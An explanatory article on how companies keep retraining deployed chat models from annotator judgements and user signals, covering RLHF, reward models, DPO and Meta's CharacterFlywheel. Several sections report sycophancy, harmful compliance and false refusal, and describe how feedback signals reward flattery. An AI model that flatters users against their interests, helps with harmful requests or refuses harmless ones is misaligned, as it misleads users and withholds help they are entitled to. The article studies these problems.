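# Iterative human evaluation and preference fine-tuning of deployed chat models

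## What it means to keep a deployed chat model well behaved

A deployed chat model is a conversational language model that the public is using. ChatGPT runs on one, and so do the AI characters on Instagram and WhatsApp. The companies behind these products keep training their models in repeated rounds. In each round, they collect people's judgements of the model's replies, train it further on those judgements, test the result, and release it in place of the old version. They hope this makes the model more accurate and safer as well as better liked, which is difficult largely because these are different goals.

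### How a chat model is made

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers feed a neural network a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the network until it predicts well what comes next. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which contains a lot of information but is not yet much use in conversation. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because web pages often do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making the model bigger does not remove this difference.

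Their remedy, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had three steps. The team hired 40 contractors. It first assembled good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained the base model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, contractors ranked several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote replies to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the language model towards the kind of reply that scored well.

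Training against a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one kind of preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on judgements of which reply is better.

The usual reason for collecting judgements instead of having the contractors write more good answers is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same conversation and a record of which one somebody judged better. Lambert adds that the winning reply only has to be better than the other, so a model can learn something from two wrong answers if one is less wrong.

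The method worked well enough that the contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But whether a model is well behaved depends on whose standard is used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

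### Why training continues after release

Doing all this once is not enough, because no laboratory can anticipate what millions of people will type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. OpenAI wrote, "Our evals won't catch everything," in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

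The way people use a model also changes. In the same post-mortem, OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year before and had not made a primary focus. The product changes too. When Meta let its AI characters make pictures, the model had to learn when a picture was welcome, and the people judging its replies had to start judging that as well.

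Fine-tuning also lets a company update a model without repeating pre-training, which would cost much more. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each update involved new training and often combined many small changes that the company had tested separately.

### One round, followed through a single conversation

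A user might ask an AI character in Hindi what to cook for a sick friend and get an answer in English. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's report on training such characters, lists this among the failures found in live traffic, along with English translations that nobody had asked for.

The user might press thumbs-down, write a complaint, or leave. Each of these is a user signal, an action the company treats as a judgment of a reply. Meta logs millions of conversations, so software filters them for privacy and safety, removes many near-duplicates, and passes a manageable sample to annotators, who are paid to judge or rewrite replies under written guidelines. An annotator sees the character's description, the conversation so far and two candidate replies, one in English and one in Hindi, and picks the Hindi one. If a reply is poor, the annotator may rewrite it. The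 choice gives the training team a preference pair, and any rewrite gives it a model answer. Once the team has enough of both, it trains a new version of the model on them.

The team then tests the new version on prompts kept out of training. Annotators compare its replies with the old version's, and automated checks count known faults. If it passes, Meta typically runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random 10% of users for a week and comparing them with another 10% who have the current version. If the results are still good, the new version goes out to everyone, the Hindi speaker gets an answer in Hindi, and the team starts collecting data again.

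Meta's reward model was itself biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts, so training against it would have made the fault worse. The team had to collect extra preference pairs to correct the reward model, as well as examples to correct the chat model. Nie and colleagues report that failures to match the user's language then fell from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test set, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

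This fault is about as easy to judge as any, because anyone who reads Hindi can recognise it. Most of what people want from a chat model is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step version of the loop for its work on users in mental distress. Three of the steps come before any training: define the harm, measure it, and have outside experts check the definitions. Even then, the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If specialists disagree about one reply in four, further training will not produce a model that all of them would call well behaved.

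### The behaviours at stake

The discussion below focuses on accuracy, hallucination, harmful compliance and false refusal. Hallucination, the typical failure of accuracy, is presenting a false statement as fact. Harmful compliance is helping with a request that the model should have refused, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. False refusal is declining a harmless request, as when a parent asks which household chemicals are poisonous and gets a lecture instead of an answer.

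Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their own interests. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) gives the definition common in earlier work, in which a model aligns its answer with a user's belief even though the belief is illogical or false. This definition is easier to test because the model's answer can be compared with a correct one. But it leaves out much of what worried OpenAI in 2025, such as replies that fuelled a user's anger or encouraged an impulsive decision. Those replies may contain no factual errors.

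These behaviours conflict with one another. A model that refused every request would never help someone poison another person, but it would also be useless for legitimate requests. Accuracy and willingness to answer also conflict. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) explained that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Some of these conflicts can be reduced. With GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method under which the model may give a partial or high-level answer where the full one could be unsafe. Someone still has to decide how much detail the model should give.

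Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. Models may help with harmful requests partly because they are too eager to please, so Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether reducing sycophancy would increase refusal in three models from the open Qwen3.5 family. They trained each model on sycophantic answers. In some runs, they artificially supplied the internal activity associated with sycophancy during training, so that training would build less of it into the model's own weights. In the largest model, this cut sycophancy by 62% relative to ordinary training on the same answers, but refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusal fell.

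A link did appear when the researchers added a line to each harmful request pressing the model to comply. The same kind of intervention then raised the largest model's refusals by 41.1% relative to ordinary training. So the guess seems right about pressured requests and mostly wrong about plain ones. The researchers had deliberately made these models sycophantic, and a commercial model might respond differently, but the results are a good reason to measure the two behaviours separately.

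Sycophancy has more than one origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their fine-tuned descendants in five model lineages. The base models already deferred to claims in the user's prompt, but the tendency to abandon an answer when the user pushes back came largely from later training. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. If it does, companies have a problem, because the training they rely on to correct behaviour also makes models more likely to abandon their answers.

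### How companies came to learn from their users

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot has most of its conversations after training, and that developers were discarding them. Their "self-feeding chatbot" estimated how satisfied the user was. When a conversation seemed to be going well, it saved the user's messages as examples to imitate, and when it seemed to have made a mistake, it asked for feedback. InstructGPT, released in March 2022, used prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the responses. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the ranking and reinforcement steps could be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the current best model.

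In August 2022, Meta tried to learn directly from the public by putting a 175-billion-parameter chatbot on an open web page with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The subtitle of its technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), promised an agent that "continually learns to responsibly engage". Within four days, Fortune (2022) reported on the bot's offensive replies and compared it with Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it produced Holocaust denial and misogyny. Meta responded that it had already gathered 70,000 conversations to improve the system. Months later, Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* noted that it was still unclear from outside whether the promised updates were happening.

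Xu, Ju and colleagues reported the outcome in June 2023, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They had collected more than 353,000 conversations, and found that about 30% of participants had been trying to trip the bot up or sending it toxic messages. The team therefore paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages, and used those judgements and the users' own feedback to decide what to train the new model on. The approach worked, with evaluators rating 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, compared with 85.3% of the old model's, but one round had taken ten months.

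By that time ChatGPT had made the practice ordinary. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a free research preview, said it wanted users' feedback, and promised regular updates. In the launch post, OpenAI also acknowledged that the model was too wordy and attributed this partly to its trainers, who had unintentionally taught the habit by preferring longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

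### The two fullest public records

Companies publish little about how they revise their models, so much of the evidence here comes from two sets of documents. The first set is OpenAI's and consists of the 2025 post-mortem, which describes how the company trains and approves ChatGPT updates, and system cards, the safety reports that accompany releases. Some system cards cover a single update. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, covers a change made on 3 October 2025 to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In May 2026 OpenAI described further work on recognising harmful intent that emerges gradually, within one conversation or across several. During training, OpenAI combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, but it does not publish how much each one counts.

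The other record, *CharacterFlywheel*, describes successive rounds in far more detail. It covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built the model on Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's general-purpose language models. Seven versions preceded the public launch on 29 July 2024, and eight more followed by April 2025. This pace was much faster than BlenderBot's, whose single round took ten months.

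Meta's main target, however, was engagement, as Nie and colleagues say directly. They define two measures of it. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised both measures. This is evidence that repeated rounds can raise engagement, but higher engagement doesn't by itself show good behaviour, since a character that flatters a lonely user into another hour of chat also raises both measures.

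The team also tracked much else. Every version had to pass safety tests before release, and on one test the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. But none of the main production metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures sycophancy or factual error. One of them is positive sentiment, which rose from roughly 45% of replies to 60%. The team counts that as an improvement, and perhaps it was, but the score would also have risen if the model had only become more flattering.

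## Where the feedback comes from and what it measures

A company has to infer whether a reply was good from which reply an annotator picked, which button a user pressed, what the user typed next, or what score another language model gave. It has far more of some of these records than of others, and they can be misleading in different ways.

### Paid annotators

Annotators' judgements are expensive, but the company decides what they judge and by what rules. According to Lambert, a laboratory typically agrees on detailed instructions with a data vendor, which then delivers judgements in weekly batches, perhaps for six weeks under a contract worth about $500,000. The laboratory usually has to throw away more of the early batches than of later ones, because the two sides are still settling what they want. It also can't stockpile judgements, because preference fine-tuning seems to work best with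 on-policy data, meaning judgements of replies produced by the current model or a closely related one.

Annotators often record both which reply they prefer and how strongly they prefer it, but most training uses only the choice. In its early work, Anthropic collected ratings on an eight-point scale and then reduced each one to which reply was preferred.

Meta had annotators evaluate its AI characters under two protocols. In the static protocol, annotators read a finished conversation and judged the last reply or replies. In the interactive protocol, they chatted with the character and judged its replies after every turn. Under both, they could rank replies by how engaging they were or answer questions about quality. The questions changed as the product did, but always included whether the reply was a false refusal and whether it was a stock phrase that the model kept reusing. In a separate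 set of live chats, annotators mildly provoked the character to see whether it would break its instructions.

Annotators who read someone else's conversation have to guess what that person wanted, while those who chat live know what they wanted but are having the conversation because they are paid to. Live annotators may also favour replies that agree with what they have just written, which is why Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answer at all.

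Live judgements were also harder to predict. Nie and colleagues report that a reward model trained on all their data up to late December 2024 picked the annotators' choice 74.6% of the time on static judgements and 65.0% on live ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

One problem is that annotators disagree. To measure the effect, Nie and colleagues sampled reply pairs from user traffic and had three people judge each pair. They trained reward models on these labels in three ways: on unanimous pairs only, on every label including contradictory ones, and on one random label per pair. They then tested each model against one random label per pair and again on unanimous pairs only.

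Training appeared to make almost no difference when models were scored against single labels. The untrained baseline scored 59.0%, and the trained models scored between 58.9% and 60.2%. On unanimous pairs, the baseline scored 66.8% and the model trained on unanimous pairs scored 70.9%. A different kind of reward model, which reads both replies together instead of scoring each separately, improved from 67.1% to 72.9%.

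The single-label test is weak when people disagree. If three people choose between two replies and don't all agree, they must split two to one. A label drawn at random from the three matches the majority only two times in three, so a model that always predicted the majority would score just 67% on those pairs. If a model became nine points better at predicting the majority, its score would rise by only three. The test would still show part of a real gain, so the trained models probably also learned little about the pairs that divided people.

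Noise did much less damage in training. The model trained on one random label per pair did as well on unanimous pairs (71.0%) as the model trained only on unanimous pairs. Random errors largely cancel out over many examples. A team with a limited budget is therefore better off using its triple judgements on the test set.

However, annotators can agree and still be wrong. If all three are impressed by length, they will agree on the longer reply, and averaging won't correct the bias. Lambert lists several such biases, including sycophancy and a preference for long answers, certain formatting and strong openings. Meta tried to limit their effect by filtering its pairs for differences in length and emoji count. Nie and colleagues warn that their result concerns engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that work requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

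### Buttons, reactions and carrying on

Users far outnumber annotators, but few of them rate anything. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share willing to give explicit feedback at 1% to 3%, and adds that those who do often have extreme opinions. On Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to any reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies get one.

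Han's team trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Because hearts are so rare, the team raised the share of replies with hearts in the million training examples to 10%. Across ten versions of the chat model, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts during A/B tests. If the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same increase in the share of thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who already like the product may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that lovable replies keep people coming back.

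It is less clear that hearts measure quality. They are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because people rarely like being refused, and filtering the training data for safety barely helped. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style.

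A button press also lacks the comparison that a preference pair provides. If one user likes a recipe and another dislikes a poem, neither has said which of two recipes is better. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by breaking up an existing set of preference pairs, keeping one reply from each and labelling it good or bad. Accuracy fell by only about 3%, so the missing comparison matters little if the labels are sound.

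Nie and colleagues tried five user signals on a character chat product: whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, a Love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and a written comment. They trained models to predict these signals and found four biases.

One problem was that feedback came late. Users tended to ignore a clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed it, so the models came to prefer wordy replies over clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the good answer possible. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie's team links this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Han's team saw a similar pattern with hearts. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one, and a chat model trained to get more hearts said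 "bye" more often.

The balance of positive and negative feedback also differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict the feedback from the type of conversation alone, whatever the quality of the reply. And scores followed the mood of earlier turns, so a weak reply in a happy conversation could score higher than a strong reply in an unhappy one.

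In all four cases the user's reaction is real, but it is partly to something other than the reply. This is worse than ordinary disagreement between annotators, because collecting more thumbs ratings reproduces the same bias more precisely instead of removing it. Meta kept annotators' preferences as its main signal and used only two of the five user signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, to help choose which model-written replies to train on.

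### Corrections typed in later messages

Continuing the conversation is an ambiguous signal. A user may send another message because they enjoyed the reply, or because it was useless and they have to ask again. The content of the new message usually makes the reason clear.

Most research on feedback in users' messages uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the users' messages. The model labeled 26.5% as another attempt at the same request with some feedback added, and 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages contained feedback.

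Other counts of the same collection differ widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found dissatisfaction in about 9% of conversations with more than one turn. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30. The counts probably differ mainly because the two teams measured different things. If a user gets a chart and then asks for a label on its vertical axis, Liu's team counts the request as negative feedback because the first chart wasn't quite what the user wanted, but a stricter reader would call it the next step in the work.

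Software also has trouble finding feedback, however it is defined. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 apply nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction, and compared its labels with those of human experts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction but 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which was more common. Liu and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to label whole conversations, and it found only 36% of the feedback that human readers had marked.

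Even a genuine correction may not be useful for other users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A chat model should not learn from this that all pasta should be vegan. They used a model to classify real corrections, and it labeled only 48% as ones that should apply to every user who asks the same question.

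### Whether training on corrections helps

The logs contain a bad reply and a complaint about it, but usually no good reply, so researchers have to get one from somewhere.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want. A model then wrote a new reply, instructed by that summary and a reminder to be safe, and this became the preferred reply in a preference pair. For the GPT-4 version of the data, the rejected reply was the one that had annoyed the user. This produced 20,281 examples. Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its own replies using the user's correction and a summary of that user's tastes from earlier conversations. They kept a rewrite only if an existing reward model scored it at least as high as the original.

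Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, DRIFT, which treats the disliked reply as the rejected one and has the current model generate a preferred reply using the user's complaint. It then trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, and repeats the process. It doesn't check that the new reply is better. In their data, users were dissatisfied in 12% of conversations and satisfied in 5%, so a method that needs only complaints has more examples to train on.

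All three teams reported gains. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.4. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares replies to general instructions, the two models' win rates rose by 9 and 12 percentage points, but by only about 3 and 2 after a correction for reply length.

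Liu and colleagues were more sceptical. They had GPT-4o-mini write better versions of replies that had drawn complaints, then trained smaller models to imitate the results. In some runs GPT-4o-mini was given the complaint, and in others only the original request. This design separates the benefit of using the complaint from the benefit of imitating a stronger model.

Two of the optimistic studies allow the same separation. The table compares training with users' feedback to the closest equivalent without it. For Shi's team, the equivalent is training on a standard dataset in which GPT-4 judged the replies and no users were involved.

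| Study and test | Without users' feedback | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: win rate against ChatGPT's original replies | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Shi and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, Phi 3 model | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Shi and colleagues: the same test, Qwen 2 model | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| Liu and colleagues: MT-Bench (short questions), Vicuna model | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues: WildBench, the same Vicuna model | 28.0 | 23.4 |

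The optimistic results look more modest this way. Jin's starting model won 32.5% of its comparisons, so most of the improvement came from rewriting and filtering, which don't require corrections from users. Without the filter, the model trained on users' corrections gained only 2.5 points. Training on complaints improved Liu's model on short questions but left its WildBench score below the original 26.0. One explanation from Liu's team is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

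Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback works but the graders fail to detect the improvement. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's comment. In real conversations, a larger model resolved 70% of complaints without the comment and 89% with it, while a smaller model went from 26% to 53%. For cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, they asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one only 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's.

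Liu's own data lend this some support. A reward model compared replies written with and without the complaint. It preferred the replies written with the complaint 19% of the time when it saw only the original request, and 48% of the time when it saw the complaint too. So what the grader sees matters a great deal, though even after seeing the complaint, the reward model preferred those replies less than half the time.

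Don-Yehiya's experiment tested only the repair of individual replies, and a comment that helps repair one reply may not help train a model for everyone. In the real conversations, a reply counted as fixed when a language model judged that it had addressed the complaint, and these judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher (kappa 0.81) on replies that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where the right answer was known. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate on those replies from 86.3% to 95.6%, an improvement that is smaller than the one in the real conversations but more trustworthy.

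The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Liu's main method, supervised fine-tuning, makes no use of the disliked reply, while DRIFT trains the model away from it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the disliked replies with losing replies that the model had written itself, the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score fell to 46.2, below where it started. Jin and colleagues also found that learning from pairs beat imitation on the same data. There are only a few experiments, but they fit the idea that a complaint is better evidence that a reply was bad than a guide to what a good one looks like.

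### Language models as graders

In these studies, language models found the complaints, wrote the better replies and judged the results. They can also replace annotators entirely. In UltraFeedback, the standard dataset that Shi's team used for comparison, GPT-4 scored four replies to each prompt, and the scores became preference pairs. Lambert notes that many teams new to preference fine-tuning use AI feedback instead of human data, and that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mixture of the two those laboratories use.

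An LLM grader is cheap and can apply a written rule to as many replies as the company likes, but what it measures depends heavily on that rule. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4, without a checklist, often preferred a model's default reply to one written to suit the user. Given a checklist of what the user wanted, it agreed with the user more often. Its choices then matched a human expert's 57% of the time, which was close to human agreement only because two human experts matched each other just 63% of the time.

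A more serious problem is that graders tend to miss the errors that models can't fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having one model act as both reviser and grader. They gave it pairs of replies from a smaller model, where only one reply in each pair had fixed a known error. The grading model picked the right reply 87.7% of the time on problems it could solve unaided, but only 72.2% of the time on problems it had solved only with feedback. If a company uses a model to grade itself or closely related models, the labels will be least reliable where the model most needs correcting.

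### Harms that no user reports

All user feedback comes from people who chose to give it, and most users send neither corrections nor hearts. Most typed feedback comes from unhappy users, which Shi and colleagues list as a bias in their dataset. Hearts come disproportionately from people having warm, personal conversations. A company could therefore conclude that its model is failing or that people love it, depending on whether it looks at corrections or hearts.

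Some harms don't show up in user feedback because the user liked the answer. Liu and colleagues found that messages whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Sycophancy has the same effect even when the user has no bad intent. Someone who wants approval for a plan to quit their job tomorrow has little reason to press thumbs-down when the model calls the plan brilliant. And if a model helps one person deceive another, the victim isn't in the chat and can't give feedback.

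The feedback also misses harms that users couldn't see. Users complain about factual errors only when they notice them, and they often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes mistakes harder to catch. The loved replies in Han's data included factual answers that users believed were correct, whether or not they were.

More feedback from the same users won't reveal these problems. Someone has to look for them using a standard those users didn't apply.

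### When the written standard changes

Companies write down their standards for a good reply. OpenAI's public version is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Annotators need more detailed instructions that cover awkward cases, but these must reflect the same idea of a good reply.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also changed some default behaviours, added guidance on using context such as earlier conversations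 and memories, and dropped much of the detailed style guidance.

A preference label records which reply an annotator judged better under the rules of the time. If an annotator rejected a reply in 2025 for breaking a style rule that no longer exists, training on that label still steers the model away from the style. The company can find and remove such labels if annotators recorded their reasons, but without those reasons it can't easily tell them from labels based on factual errors. Older labels may also not fit the new guidance on context, because an annotator who saw one conversation, without the user's memories, may not have had the information that the current standard requires.

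When the Spec changes, a company can pay people to judge the old pairs again, discard those pairs, or keep them and hope that newer labels outweigh them. Labels from LLM graders are easier to update, because the company can change the written rules and run the grader again. Users' thumbs and hearts don't need revision, because users weren't applying the Spec when they gave them.

Meta mostly avoided the problem by changing its annotation guidelines as little as possible. The reward model trained on data up to December 2024 scored 74.2% on static judgements from September, while the model trained in September scored 72.5%. Nie and colleagues credit the consistent guidelines for keeping new labels from conflicting with old ones. They still had to adjust the guidelines when one version of the model began to overuse emojis.

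The October revision may not have made many of OpenAI's old labels wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. This matters for annotation because annotators disagree on hard cases, and "care" leaves more room for disagreement than a formatting rule does. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and said it was exploring new training methods.

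## How each round of feedback becomes a new model

To adjust a network's billions of parameters using a preference pair, a company needs a formula that turns the judgement into a number that training can raise or lower. Most methods start from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every reply has a score, and that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

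$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $e$ is about 2.718. The predicted preference for A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $r_A$ is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, written as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$.

To train a reward model, developers look for scores that would have made the annotators' actual choices likely. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

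$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ is the reply the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$. Suppose an annotator preferred a Hindi answer to an English one. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the Hindi answer one point higher than the English one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training changes the reward model more in the second case.

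The formula fits clear preferences better than narrow ones. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, the reward model for helpfulness scored the annotators' preferred response higher 80.7% of the time when they had rated it significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

Only the gap between scores for replies to the same prompt matters, so adding five points to every reply to one prompt changes nothing, and scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they looked for prompts that their AI characters handled badly. Picking the prompts with the lowest average scores gave them four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, partly because longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty. They switched to prompts where several replies from the same model got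 very different scores. The model can write a good reply to those prompts but doesn't do so reliably, so training has good replies to reinforce.

### Raising the score without losing the old model

The next step is to make the chat model write replies that score well. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's replies. In the second term, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives reply $y$ to conversation $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a reference model, usually the chat model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over replies from the model in training. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their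 behavior becomes more different. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

Without this KL penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the single highest-scoring reply. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained only to maximise a safety score, which would tend to avoid answering at all. The penalty also keeps the model's replies similar to those the reward model was trained on, because a high score may mean little for replies that are very different.

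The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1.

Suppose the model has only two possible answers to the Hindi speaker. It gives the Hindi answer 10% of the time and the English answer 90% of the time, and the Hindi answer scores one point higher. Training should raise the Hindi answer's probability to 23% with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.96% with $\beta = 0.1$. A reply that the reference model would never write stays at zero whatever its score, because the formula multiplies old probabilities. This is one reason to show the model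 good examples before this stage.

Nobody can compute the solution directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. Reinforcement learning approximates it, using an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to make high-scoring replies slightly more likely in many small steps. Training often stops long before the model reaches the exact solution. In early work at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the penalty at 0.001 and thought it might be completely unnecessary (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). With a penalty that small, the formula would multiply the odds of a reply one point better by $e^{1000}$, so the amount of training must have been the main limit on how much the model changed.

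### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also works in reverse. If it gives the best model for any set of scores, then any model implies a set of scores:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

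$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the same loss as before, with the chat model's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. Each step makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the rejected reply higher. The chat model doesn't have to generate replies during training, which is partly why DPO takes less compute than PPO and is usually more stable.

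DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected replies, so it can fall even while the chosen reply becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta countered this by adding a small term that rewards the model for imitating the chosen reply. Meta also left the markers that begin and end a message out of the loss, because both replies contain them and DPO would otherwise push their likelihood up and down at once. With the markers included, models could repeat themselves at the end of a reply or stop abruptly. Nie and colleagues also left out the end marker, as one of several measures that reduced endless repetition in live traffic by 57.8%.

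A deeper limitation of ordinary DPO is its fixed set of preference pairs, which become less like the model's own replies as training changes the model.

### Meta's training sequence, stage by stage

CharacterFlywheel uses nearly all of these methods in one round. It starts with the filtered sample of user traffic, in which at least 10% of the conversations are first exchanges and no character accounts for more than 3%. Without these limits, the new version would learn mostly from long chats with a few popular characters.

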